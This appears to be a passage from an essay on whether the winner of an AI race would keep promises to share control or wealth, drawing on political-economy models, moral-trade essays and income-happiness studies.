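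A ruler can have a reason to keep a promise even if nobody can enforce it, since robbing people this year leaves less to take next year. In Acemoglu's model, citizens decide how hard to work and the ruler then decides how much to tax. The citizens produce 1 unit a year if they trust him and hide their work from him if they don't. He can also take income *N* from oil, mines and other natural resources every year, whatever the citizens do. *S* is the yearly surplus that people create by working in the open instead of in hiding, and a dollar next year is worth *β* dollars to the ruler today.

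A ruler who breaks his word takes 1 + *N* this year and only *N* in each later year, which is worth 1 + *N*/(1 − *β*) in total. One who keeps his word can collect at most *N* + *S* every year, worth (*N* + *S*)/(1 − *β*). The term in *N* is the same on both sides and cancels, so an honest arrangement can last only if

*S*/(1 − *β*) ≥ 1.

With *β* at 0.9, the surplus from trust has to be at least a tenth of what the citizens produce. The ruler is honest because he needs the citizens' work. Oil wealth makes no difference, because he has it either way.

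If AI and robots do all the work, the winner's income is like the oil and *S* is close to zero. The condition then fails no matter how patient the winner is. The winner also wouldn't need people to enforce its will. *Extreme power concentration* points out that loyal AI systems would not refuse orders or delay carrying them out.

*N* cancels only if the ruler is secure. In an extension of the model, citizens can try to remove a ruler who has robbed them. Suppose *S* is only 0.05, so that no amount of oil would make a secure ruler keep his promise. If each attempt to remove him has a 1 per cent chance of success and citizens lose almost nothing by trying, the promise holds once *N* reaches about 0.53. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it holds once *N* reaches about 5. Abundance helps a lot here, because a ruler who cheats also risks losing the oil. But a decisive strategic advantage reduces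 the chance of removal to zero, and *N* cancels again.

So a winner should be bound to its promises before it wins. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a model in which an AI is the stronger party and humanity the weaker. A commitment is most likely to work if the two sides make it while humans still have leverage, partly because they have to bargain over its terms. The model also implies that the AI will offer something in return for cooperation only if it cannot get the same cooperation from someone else.

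People may need some control to ensure that even a promise of money is kept. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank plans for sharing wealth by how much control they give people over the machines that produce it. Under a basic income, citizens have little control beyond voting for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A state investment fund also gives the government a shareholder's rights, and giving citizens their own shares lets them hold those rights directly. The plan that gives the most control would have each citizen hold a "kill switch" for some piece of valuable equipment, which would replace the power to strike. The plans that best protect people against a broken promise also require a winner to give up the most control.

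Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, without giving the recipients kill switches. They attribute this to taxpayers' support for a legal system that punishes any one of them who cheats. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage has no fellow taxpayers strong enough to punish it.

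### Elites that turned growth away

In 1850 the United States had 14,518 kilometres of railway, Britain 9,797 and the German states 5,856. The Habsburg empire had 1,357 and Russia 501. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use these figures to ask why some countries adopt the best technology so late.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an incumbent blocks a rival with sufficiently better technology only if growth threatens its hold on power. If it is certain to stay in power, it lets the rival in and collects the tax. They object to the common view that people who would lose money from a new technology stop it, because a group strong enough to ban an invention should also be strong enough to allow it and tax the profits. The Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, had every economic reason to stop mechanisation but could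 not.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) develops the idea of a political replacement effect. Innovation makes the economy larger, but it also causes upheaval and can enrich the ruler's opponents. The ruler compares a larger income he might lose with a smaller, safer one.

In the model, rulers who face fierce competition and rulers who are totally secure allow growth, while those in between block it. In one numerical example, an innovation raises output by 10 per cent. A ruler who has no advantage over his rivals survives with probability 0.5 if he allows it and 0.4 if he blocks it, because citizens punish him for stagnation, so he allows it. A moderately secure ruler survives with probability 0.7 if he allows it and is completely safe if he blocks it. Allowing it is worth 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 of his present position, so he blocks it. A ruler whom nobody can remove is safe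 either way, so he allows it and takes the extra 10 per cent.

The country's existing wealth doesn't affect this choice, since it multiplies both sides of the comparison. Acemoglu and Robinson then add a fixed benefit of holding office, such as feudal dues, that does not grow with the economy. With this addition, a ruler may stop blocking once tax revenue is large enough compared with the dues, which fits the argument from abundance. But the moderately secure ruler in the example would keep blocking at any level of wealth.

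Acemoglu and Robinson read nineteenth-century Europe this way, though they call the interpretation speculative. British landowners felt secure behind the House of Lords, and the Prussian aristocracy allied with the new industrialists, so neither resisted industry much in the end. The Russian and Austrian elites had more to fear and more feudal income to protect. The historian Alexander Gerschenkron, whom they quote, wrote that Austria-Hungary came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Russia changed course only after losing the Crimean War, when its backwardness had become a military danger.

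### A winner that already has the wealth

The tsars could have become richer by taking a political risk. The winner of an AI race is already rich, so nobody can offer it growth in return for power. It also has no stronger neighbour to frighten it into reform. It is in the position of a ruler whom nobody can remove, and the model's prediction for such a ruler is fairly encouraging, because he has no reason to keep other people poor.

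But letting people grow rich is different from letting them decide. A railway may or may not weaken a ruler, but giving others a binding vote reduces his power by definition. British landowners did not resist the industrial revolution, but they fought for years over who could vote, and in the 1840s the authorities defeated the Chartists, a mass movement for political reform. Parliament widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that industry had created wealthy businessmen and then a powerful working class, and that these groups forced the aristocracy to give way. They were able to do so because the economy depended on their money and labour. An AI winner would have machines to do the same work, so it would not depend on people who could demand the vote.

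Acemoglu's point about pensions also applies here. Once others have a binding say over everything, the winner's fortune depends on their goodwill, and a larger fortune means more to lose. With logarithmic utility, a winner left with a fixed pension of 1 unit would lose 4.6 points of utility if it had started with 100 units and 9.2 if it had started with 10,000. A constitution could limit what voters may take, but the winner would then depend on the voters to respect it.

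These elites are limited evidence of how a winner would feel, because in all three models rulers want power for the income it brings. The theory predicts that the Russian nobility would have welcomed the railways if someone could have guaranteed its income forever. The models give good reason to doubt that a secure ruler can make a binding promise, but they don't show how much a ruler would give up to keep control for its own sake. That amount is *b* in the traditionalist's case, and it might be small.

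### How much power people want

Bostrom and colleagues think that it is small for typical people. They argue that most people would much rather have guaranteed power over one life, their own, than a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of no power at all. Both options give power over one life on average, so preferring the guaranteed one suggests that each additional life is worth less to them than the one before. In the terms used above, most people are close to being private winners. They would give up running the world for fairly little in return, as long as nobody interfered with their own affairs.

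This is the best answer to the reply from control, and it is probably right about most people. Few seem to much want to set the zoning rules in a distant city. But the example shows only that power over ten lives is worth less than ten times as much as power over one. Someone who valued it nine times as much would make the same choice and still want a lot of power. The gamble also risks the chooser's own freedom, which people may value for reasons unrelated to ruling others. A better test would be to guarantee that freedom and then ask people what they would give for control over a thousand strangers, or a million.

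A winner has that guarantee. A winner is also unlikely to be a random member of the public, because the same satiable wants that make people safe to trust with power also keep them from taking risks at long odds to get it, as in the earlier example of the coup. Suppose one person in a hundred has an unlimited appetite for power, and such people are fifty times as likely as others to compete for it. They would then make up about a third of the competitors. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to see how such people would not be overrepresented.

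A winner could be more typical than this. A scientist may lead an AI project out of curiosity, or because the other candidates seem worse. If the winner is a democratic state, its voters may have ordinary tastes and no wish to govern anyone else. But an organisation can pursue aims that few of its members would pursue alone, and whoever directs the AI for it may have reached that position by wanting it more than their colleagues did.

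A winner can also have unselfish reasons for strongly wanting control. One who believes that trillions of future lives depend on getting the decision right may think that keeping the promise to share it would be wrong. That winner has much more to lose than one who mainly wants comfort and privacy, who could let other people decide about the galaxies and lose almost nothing.

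## Whether agreement or division can lower the price of control

Some people accept that control is the main thing a party gives up by keeping a promise to share decisions, and look for ways to reduce that loss. One way is for everyone to come to want roughly the same things. Another is for each party to run its own territory, so that few decisions have to go to a common vote.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines both possibilities. Its question is how likely the future is to be nearly as good as it could be, rather than what a winner would give up, but most of its reasoning also applies here.

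### If everyone came to agree

If enough careful thought would lead everybody to the same moral view, the winner could hand a decision to an assembly and expect it to choose what the winner would have chosen anyway. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed something close to this about moral agreement, and so thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future. But if agreement is certain, the others lose nothing when the winner breaks its promise to share the decision. Sharing matters most when people disagree, and that is also when the winner gives up the most by doing it.

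Forethought thinks such wide agreement is unlikely, because it would require most people with power to find the right view and also to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and happens to believe that this is best, may keep helping them even after learning that something else is better.

People agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement reveals little about ultimate aims. Suppose one person thinks a good life consists of pleasure and another thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Both would want to cure malaria today. With far better technology, the first might aim for unbroken bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the second would consider a poor life. Abundance could therefore raise the control cost by giving people the means to pursue aims that the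 winner dislikes.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow large as they do more. Some of today's agreement comes from outside pressure of a kind that nobody could put on a winner. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the US government was pressing it hard and its president announced a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

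The spread of liberal values over the past two centuries gives some hope, but its causes may not last. Societies with these values may have done better economically because economies needed human labour. Much progress also came from mistreated groups that protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. A company could also design digital workers that never complain.

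AI advisers could settle many disputes that are really about facts. If two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, better forecasts might resolve their disagreement. But politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and a winner could do the same with its AI. Even honest advice may not change what people do. Forethought gives the example of someone who suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Most people in that position would presumably still buy their partner a birthday present.

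The essay's main argument is that agreement is doubtful whether or not moral facts exist. If they do, they are probably strange enough that many people would refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If they don't, people who start with different moral views have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two utilitarians who want to maximize pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

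These doubts about full agreement are convincing, but a winner can keep its promise with only partial agreement. A winner who would be content with many different futures only needs the assembly to choose one of them. Partial agreement helps the utilitarian winner of the previous section less, because its loss grows with resources. To lose no more than the 40 points it lost at 100 units, it would have to think the others' choice 99 per cent as good as its own at 10,000 units, and 99.99 per cent as good at a million.

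### A winner that doubts itself

A winner may be unsure what it ought to want. Suppose it thinks a moral question has a right answer and gives itself a 70 per cent chance of finding it. If two other people are equally good judges, and all three make their mistakes independently, a majority of the three will be right 78 per cent of the time, so the winner should expect to do better by accepting the vote. If it thinks each of the others is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about half the time, and the winner should decide alone.

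A winner that respects other people's judgment could listen to them and still keep the final say. A binding vote offers more than listening does to a winner that doubts its own ability to listen, perhaps because it expects to be surrounded by flatterers and obedient AI advisers. The case for a vote is weaker if the winner thinks values are a matter of personal preference. It would still have reason to invite scrutiny, since others could point out its inconsistencies, but it would learn little from their votes about what it would itself want after more thought.

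In *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, MacAskill (2025) adds that people may be much more willing to bind themselves to a widely accepted process now than later, because nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection. A long reflection would gradually remove that uncertainty, and with it one of the winner's reasons for accepting the result.

### Trading across moral differences

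Division doesn't require people to agree. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and eats meat because it is convenient. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other values much more, and both think the world is better for it.

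Direct opponents can trade too. If a supporter and an opponent of gun control plan to give $1,000 each to rival campaigns, their donations will largely cancel out. They could agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

Forethought applies the idea to space. Most people might want a pleasant, fairly familiar society and be satisfied with the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants as many happy lives as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, both groups get nearly everything they want.

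Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 galaxies and the winner has linear values, so each galaxy it controls is worth one point to it. The others have satiable wants. Running the Milky Way is worth 100 points to them, and running the remaining 999 galaxies would add only one more point in total. The winner has a 60 per cent chance of winning a single vote on what to do with all the galaxies. The last column shows how the others would fare if their values were also linear.

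| Arrangement | Winner | Others, if satiable | Others, if linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner decides alone | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| One vote on everything | 600 | 40.4 | 400 |
| Others get the Milky Way | 999 | 100 | 1 |
| Others get 400 galaxies, including the Milky Way | 600 | 100.4 | 400 |

When the others are satiable, giving them the Milky Way instead of a vote cuts the winner's loss from 400 points to 1 and leaves the others more than twice as well off. Division works equally well when the winner is satiable and the others have linear values. The winner could keep the Milky Way and give them 999 galaxies, losing one point.

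If both sides have linear values, dividing the galaxies doesn't reduce the winner's loss. The others will want 400 galaxies to give up a 40 per cent chance of all 1,000, so the winner loses 400 points either way. Forethought expects linear values to become more common as people grow rich enough to satisfy their other wants.

Two linear parties might still find a use of resources that suits them both. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about freedom could each build a society with plenty of both. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that such a compromise can at most double what each party gets. If each starts with one galaxy, the best compromise gives each the full value of two. People with similar views can find it especially hard to compromise. Two people who think worship matters most, but worship different gods, have less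 to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Ord explains that each side in a trade compares the deal with what would happen without it. If the alternative is a vote, both sides gain from giving the satiable party the Milky Way. But a winner that is free to break its promise can take all 1,000 galaxies, and the others have nothing to offer in return, so handing over the Milky Way would be a gift. The winner would give up a thousandth of what it has, or a millionth if there were a million galaxies, so the slight magnanimity that Bostrom and colleagues describe would be enough. When others want only a limited territory, division makes a promise about control behave like a promise of a minimum income, which growth makes cheaper to keep.

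### Caring what happens elsewhere

The argument so far assumes that the others don't mind what the winner does in its own galaxies. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, argues that moral preferences differ from tastes because they concern how other people behave. A Jewish worker and a Christian worker can swap shifts so that each has their own holy days free, and neither needs the other to believe anything different. A vegetarian who makes a trade with a friend so that he stops eating meat would still prefer that he agreed with her, so trade can only narrow the gap between them.

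Suppose the others find the winner's plans so offensive that they lose 0.2 points for each galaxy it controls. If they take the Milky Way and leave the winner 999 galaxies, they end up at about −100. The single vote gives them about −80 on average, so they would rather risk everything on a chance to stop the winner everywhere.

Pelc surveyed 2,244 Americans during the 2024 election campaign to test how willing people are to make moral trades. Each imagined having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting someone who planned to give $100 to the other side. They were then offered a deal in which both would give to a charity instead. 86 per cent accepted when the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, and 73 per cent when they were the two sides of the abortion debate. Of the specific worries listed, people most often chose that the other person wouldn't keep the deal. People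 with stronger convictions were less keen, as were those who had first read about vote trading in Congress, although Pelc had expected the reading to make the idea seem more normal.

This is encouraging evidence that ordinary people are willing to compromise. But it is weak evidence about how a winner would treat people who have nothing to withhold, because the money was imaginary and each side had the same amount to withhold.

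According to Forethought, superintelligence might make contracts unbreakable and very cheap to draw up, which would remove the fear of cheating. But it might not solve another problem Ord raises. Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and even Paul may not know. Worse, somebody with no objection to meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay them to stop.

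### Threats, missing voices and hostile majorities

A threat is a harsher way to exploit what someone else cares about. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob will probably wish that Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

Even a few threats could do great damage if people carried them out. MacAskill supposes that carried-out threats use up 1 per cent of all resources. The future then loses 2 percentage points of its value if bad things count as much as good ones, but becomes worse than nothing if they count a hundred times as much. Existing laws forbid blackmail but allow a good deal of other pressure, and it may be very hard to distinguish the two objectively.

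Threats make division less attractive to the winner, because someone could use any territory it gives up to prepare threats against it. The winner would want the right to inspect these territories, and their owners would want protection from the winner, so the parties would still need some common policing.

Moral trade also helps only views that someone with power holds, and a single winner would have nobody to trade with. If one person in a thousand holds a certain view and ten random people divide up the future, there is only a 1 per cent chance that any of them holds it. If ten thousand random people divide it up, at least one of them almost certainly will.

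Spreading power widely has its own danger, because a majority may ban things that it doesn't much value but a minority values highly. MacAskill compares this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. A minority prizes these drugs, and they are arguably not very harmful to society. A winner with unusual tastes would have good reason to fear such bans, and might share power only under a constitution that left it free to do as it liked in its own territory.

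If the winner wants to run simulations of minds in pain, the others may not be able to accept a constitution that protects its freedom to do so, because the simulated minds would be left unprotected. Protecting those minds would take away some of the winner's control. The winner may see such a restriction as the intolerance of a majority, while everyone else may see it as an ordinary law against cruelty.

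### Money without control

Dividing the world's income is easier than dividing control over what produces it. This is why Trammell and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, rank a basic income below share ownership for the control it gives people. Suppose the winner's companies earn $100 trillion a year and it passes on 40 per cent, either as a basic income or by giving citizens two-fifths of the companies as shares, with or without votes. If the companies pay out all their profits, citizens receive $40 trillion a year in every case. Only the voting shares give them any votes in the companies, and the winner can still outvote their 40 per cent with its 60.

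Trammell and Ho acknowledge that control has more than one dimension. A democratic state fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of small shareholders would have separately, and a company's rules could let minority shareholders veto certain changes. People could also spend a basic income on voting shares, or on something more tangible such as a family farm, if the winner were willing to sell. But some people would save too little. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone, including people who own nothing, against domination by the rich, so individuals may buy less of it than would be best for society.

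The arrangement that gives people the least control is what Trammell and Ho call a philanthropic equilibrium. The owners of the robots value one another's cooperation, and each cooperates only with owners who make a yearly payment to the rest of the population. Everyone else then has an income, but no law or tax secures it. Trammell and Ho warn that a sudden change in what the owners expect of one another, or a new bargain among them, could end the payments. They know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

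The people who receive the money are not players in the game. If five owners agree to stop paying, none of them has any reason to punish the others.

### What stays on the shared agenda

Division can greatly reduce the number of decisions that parties must make together. Each party can choose its own religion, family customs, art and working life, and decide whether to use up its resources quickly or save them. Parties that want different things can trade, for instance by giving the habitable planets to those who want to live on them and the most beautiful regions to those who want to preserve them. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, calls trade and compromise the most likely way to get close to an ideal future, though far from guaranteed.

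Before any of this, someone has to decide who gets a territory, how large it is, and whether minds created later will get one too. The parties also have to agree on whether to settle distant space at all. The summary assigns Earth to environmentalists and distant galaxies to utilitarians, but that would not satisfy an environmentalist who wants the galaxies left wild. Anyone who cares about minds outside their own territory will also still need to negotiate the legal standing of digital minds and the rules for creating them. The parties also still have to deal with threats, and with dangers that could spread across a whole galaxy.

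Taxes may have to stay there too. Forethought's paper on moral public goods imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can spend it on a private project or on something that everyone values, and each values the private project a thousand times as much. Left alone, they all choose private projects. If they all switched, each would get a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much to them, making them a thousand times better off. But each owner would do even better if the others switched and they kept their own private project.

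Voluntary contracts may not be enough to fund common goods. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one refusal blocks it. If it needs only 90 per cent, people have reason to hold out and hope that others will sign. Some might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the common good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. People who foresee this have reason to keep a government that can tax them for goods they vote for. The gains from doing so depend on what people want, and would vanish if everyone spent a fixed fraction of their wealth on common goods whatever the price. But a winner that accepts such a government gives up some control over its own territory as well as over everyone else's.

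The remaining decisions would be easier to share if they were temporary. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, especially where nobody yet knows enough to choose well, such as on rights for AI systems and the use of space. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should lapse after 19 years. A winner gives up less if it is bound for 20 years rather than for ever, but the others also get less, because the winner may be much stronger by the time of renewal. MacAskill worries that groups would spend huge sums competing for influence just before each renewal. Expiry dates also don't help with decisions that nobody can reverse, such as sending self-replicating spacecraft to other galaxies.

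## Whether the winner's wants run out as wealth grows

Dividing the galaxies left the winner almost as well off, as long as one side had limited wants. Growth makes it easier to give away a fixed share of wealth only if γ, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses value, is above 1. Both results depend on how much people still want once they are very rich.

### How fast an extra dollar loses value

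Doubling someone's income halves the value of their next dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. Nobody can observe γ directly, so economists infer it from what people do. Most of them look at saving. When interest rates rise, people can gain by spending less now and more later, but someone with a high γ dislikes uneven spending and will hardly adjust. Others study how food purchases respond to prices and incomes, or how much insurance people buy. A few infer γ from income tax schedules, which requires the very strong assumption that governments set the rates so that every taxpayer makes an equal sacrifice.

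Pooling 158 American and British studies gives an average γ of 1.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. Individual estimates vary much more widely. Of those based on saving, about one in seven is negative, which would mean that people value extra money more as they get richer, and about a quarter are above 5.

Economists can also compare people's incomes with how happy they say they are. *The Marginal Utility of Income* used six surveys that together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and found values between 1.19 and 1.34. The method requires an assumption about the happiness scale, usually that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 6 to 7. Hammitt (2026), writing about how to weigh costs and benefits to rich and poor people, notes that every approach needs strong assumptions and concludes that choosing the weights takes judgment.

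If γ is 1.26, near the middle of the happiness estimates, the utility a winner loses by giving away half its wealth is proportional to *W*<sup>−0.26</sup>, so a thousandfold increase in wealth reduces the loss to about a sixth. Giving away half would then reduce the winner's utility as much as giving away 12 per cent would have before the growth. The table gives the equivalent percentage for several values of γ.

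| γ | No growth | Wealth grows 1,000 times | Wealth grows 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.26 | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 1.61 | 50% | 1.3% | 0.02% |

The average estimates of γ support the argument from abundance, even for a promise to share half. But the estimates vary enough that 0.9 is not far from 1.26, and a γ of 0.9 would make the promise harder to keep as the winner grew richer.

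### Whether happiness levels off

The argument would be stronger still if money stopped mattering above some income. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton seemed to find such a point when they analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. They reported that day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. If the winner's happiness followed this pattern, the winner could give away nearly everything without feeling worse.

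Matthew Killingsworth reached a different result in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000* (2021). He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, prompting them on their phones to say how they felt at that moment. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low earners. If the happiness scale measures utility, then utility is logarithmic and γ is exactly 1. Giving up a given share would then be the same sacrifice however much wealth grew.

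Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) concluded that Gallup's yes-or-no questions could identify unhappy people but could not separate the fairly happy from the very happy, because most people with high incomes said they had smiled and enjoyed themselves the day before.

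In Killingsworth's phone data, happiness levelled off as income rose only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope against log income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Near the top of the happiness distribution, the slope became steeper above $100,000. Kniesner treats these results as evidence about how the marginal utility of income differs between people at different incomes. Taken literally, they imply that growth would make sharing easier for an unhappy winner and harder for a happy one. But the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they got richer.

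Even the levelling off among the unhappy is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier work instead of estimating it, and that their method allowed happiness to jump at that point. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a line with a bend did not fit clearly better than a straight one. Any flattening might begin only above $200,000, where there are few observations.

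The size of the effect may matter more here than the shape of the curve. Killingsworth and colleagues found that median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000. Income doubles about four times over that range, so each doubling corresponds to a little over one point. If the same trend continued at higher incomes, giving away half of any fortune would lower the winner's happiness by about one point. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache, so halving an income should matter less than a sixth as much as a headache.

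This helps the case for keeping the promise, but growth isn't the reason, because the loss is small at every income. The loss is also one of mood, and people don't choose only by how they expect to feel. Someone who works eighty-hour weeks to build a company may be no happier for it and still refuse to give half the company away.

### Millionaires on the same scale

Few people in these surveys earned more than $500,000 a year. For his next study, which Bloomberg reported in *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), Killingsworth compared his original sample with rich people from two older surveys. On a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, people earning $15,000 to $30,000 averaged just above 4, those earning around $100,000 averaged about 4.6, and the rich averaged between 5.5 and 6. The gap between the rich and the middle was almost three times the gap between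 the middle and the bottom.

Wants do not appear to run out, but the rich people answered different surveys at different times. Money magazine puts their number at about 2,200. Nearly all of them seem to come from a research firm's survey of 2,129 millionaires in 17 countries, done for a large financial institution. Only a quarter of those millionaires lived in the United States. The remaining rich respondents were 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans, each worth over $125 million.

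In *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) had already compared those millionaires with one another. Average satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 across wealth levels from $1.5 million to more than $15 million. People with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than people with less than $3 million. Among the millionaires, a difference in wealth of at least fivefold went with less than a fifth of a point of satisfaction, whereas a four- or fivefold difference in income went with about half a point in Killingsworth's ordinary sample.

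Income and wealth are different, but the comparison within one survey seems more informative to me than the comparison between surveys, because the same firm asked everyone in it the same question.

 Within that survey the value of extra wealth falls quickly, as the argument from abundance requires.

Neither comparison proves that money causes the satisfaction, a point acknowledged in Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of Killingsworth's business school. Donnelly and colleagues also found that millionaires who had earned their money were moderately happier than those who had inherited it, so some of the satisfaction may come from having succeeded.

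In CBS News' *Yes, money can buy happiness*, Killingsworth said it was "hard to say" whether happiness levels off at some amount of wealth. He suspects that money matters largely because it gives people more control over their own lives. A winner would have that control long before it owned a galaxy.

### What the very rich give away

Giving is a more direct test than happiness because it costs the giver money. Bostrom and colleagues compare a gift of 5 per cent with the ten richest Americans' average of 10 per cent, but they do not specify whether that average is a share of yearly income or of total wealth, which makes a large difference.

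Suppose someone has $100 billion and earns 7 per cent on it, or $7 billion a year. Giving away 10 per cent of that income would be $700 million a year, and the fortune would keep growing. Giving away $10 billion over thirty years would average about $330 million a year, a little under 5 per cent of current income. A winner that gave 5 per cent of output would be half as generous as these donors if they give 10 per cent of their income, and about as generous if they have given 10 per cent of their fortune over thirty years.

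An average over ten people can also hide large differences between them. If two of them give 40 per cent and eight give 2.5 per cent, the average is 10 per cent, but a winner picked at random from the ten would probably be one of the eight. Giving 2.5 per cent would still be enough for a minimum income after a little more growth, but it would fall far short of a promise of half.

Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise to give away at least half of their wealth, but they can do so through their wills. A winner who expected to live for thousands of years could make the same promise and not have to pay for a very long time. Donors also usually choose the cause, so even a generous one may have little experience of letting others decide.

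### New things to want

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economists Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Phil Trammell discussed what would remain scarce after AGI. Imas's main candidate was goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell sharply, while bids for the AI print did not change.

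If a winner wants human company or human art, other people still have something to offer it. This gives them some bargaining power, but probably not much, because the winner needs only a few people and can choose from billions.

Trammell expects machines to keep producing new things to want. He imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting life in a much richer society. The Mongolian might have expected everyone to have enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. A winner might likewise have all it wants of everything sold today and still badly want something not yet invented.

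Computing power shows that wants may or may not run out as wealth grows. Its price fell quickly for decades, and Trammell joked that under Moore's law the value of computation halved every 18 months because people were running out of uses for it. But Patel pointed out that H100 chips, which run AI models, cost more to rent than they had three years earlier, even though better chips had since appeared. Smarter models had made the same chip more useful.

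A longer life may be the most important new good. If staying alive takes a steady supply of energy, twice the resources could sustain someone for twice as many years. Even a selfish winner might then value resources almost in proportion to their amount, unless everyone had a right to live as long as they liked. Bostrom and colleagues add that people who expect to live that long may start to care about resources that will take a very long time to reach.

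### Being ahead of other people

Invention does not help with positional goods, the subject of the economist Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked staff and students at Harvard to choose between two worlds with the same prices: one where they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and one where they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

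How much a winner loses by sharing its wealth depends on whether it cares about being the richest or about how many times richer it is than everyone else. Suppose it has a million units of wealth and a hundred other people have one unit each. Giving each of them nine more units costs it 900, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of what it has. A winner that only wants to be the richest loses nothing it cares about, but one that wants to be a million times richer than everyone else ends up only about 100,000 times richer. The same gift would still cut that ratio by about nine-tenths if the winner started with a thousand times as much wealth, so growth in its wealth doesn't make this loss any smaller.

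Imas thinks that people who build fortunes mostly want their peers to admire them, and notes that many industrial magnates of the past later built libraries. Giving money away is one of the better ways for such people to gain status. But a winner may have no peers left, and it may not much value the admiration of people who depend on it.

### People who never have enough

Some people can always find a use for more capital. Trammell argues that they will come to own most of the world's wealth, even if they are rare, because they save more of what they earn. Suppose two people start out equally rich, but one's fortune grows by 10 per cent a year and the other's grows by only 5 per cent because its owner spends more. After a century, the first person has about 105 times as much as the second and owns 99 per cent of their combined wealth.

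Imas objected that people rarely want to accumulate wealth for its own sake, but had no answer to the point that a few people who do might be enough. According to Trammell, such people have always existed, but they have not taken over the economy because they died, and their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Much longer lives would remove that check.

Patel offered Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk as examples. Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend the money, but he leaves most of his wealth in the company, which builds more data centres. Musk talks about building machines on the Moon to launch cargo into space. This is weak evidence of linear values, since someone who wanted to stay in charge of a company, or to beat a rival, would behave much the same way.

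A clearer case is a utilitarian who wants to use the energy of the stars to create happy beings. Trammell said this was one way a person's desire for wealth could be almost insatiable. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable stars could support around 10<sup>58</sup> digital minds, or at least 10<sup>38</sup> per star. This winner could see handing over even one star for somebody's private enjoyment as a catastrophe.

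### From today's incomes to a winner's

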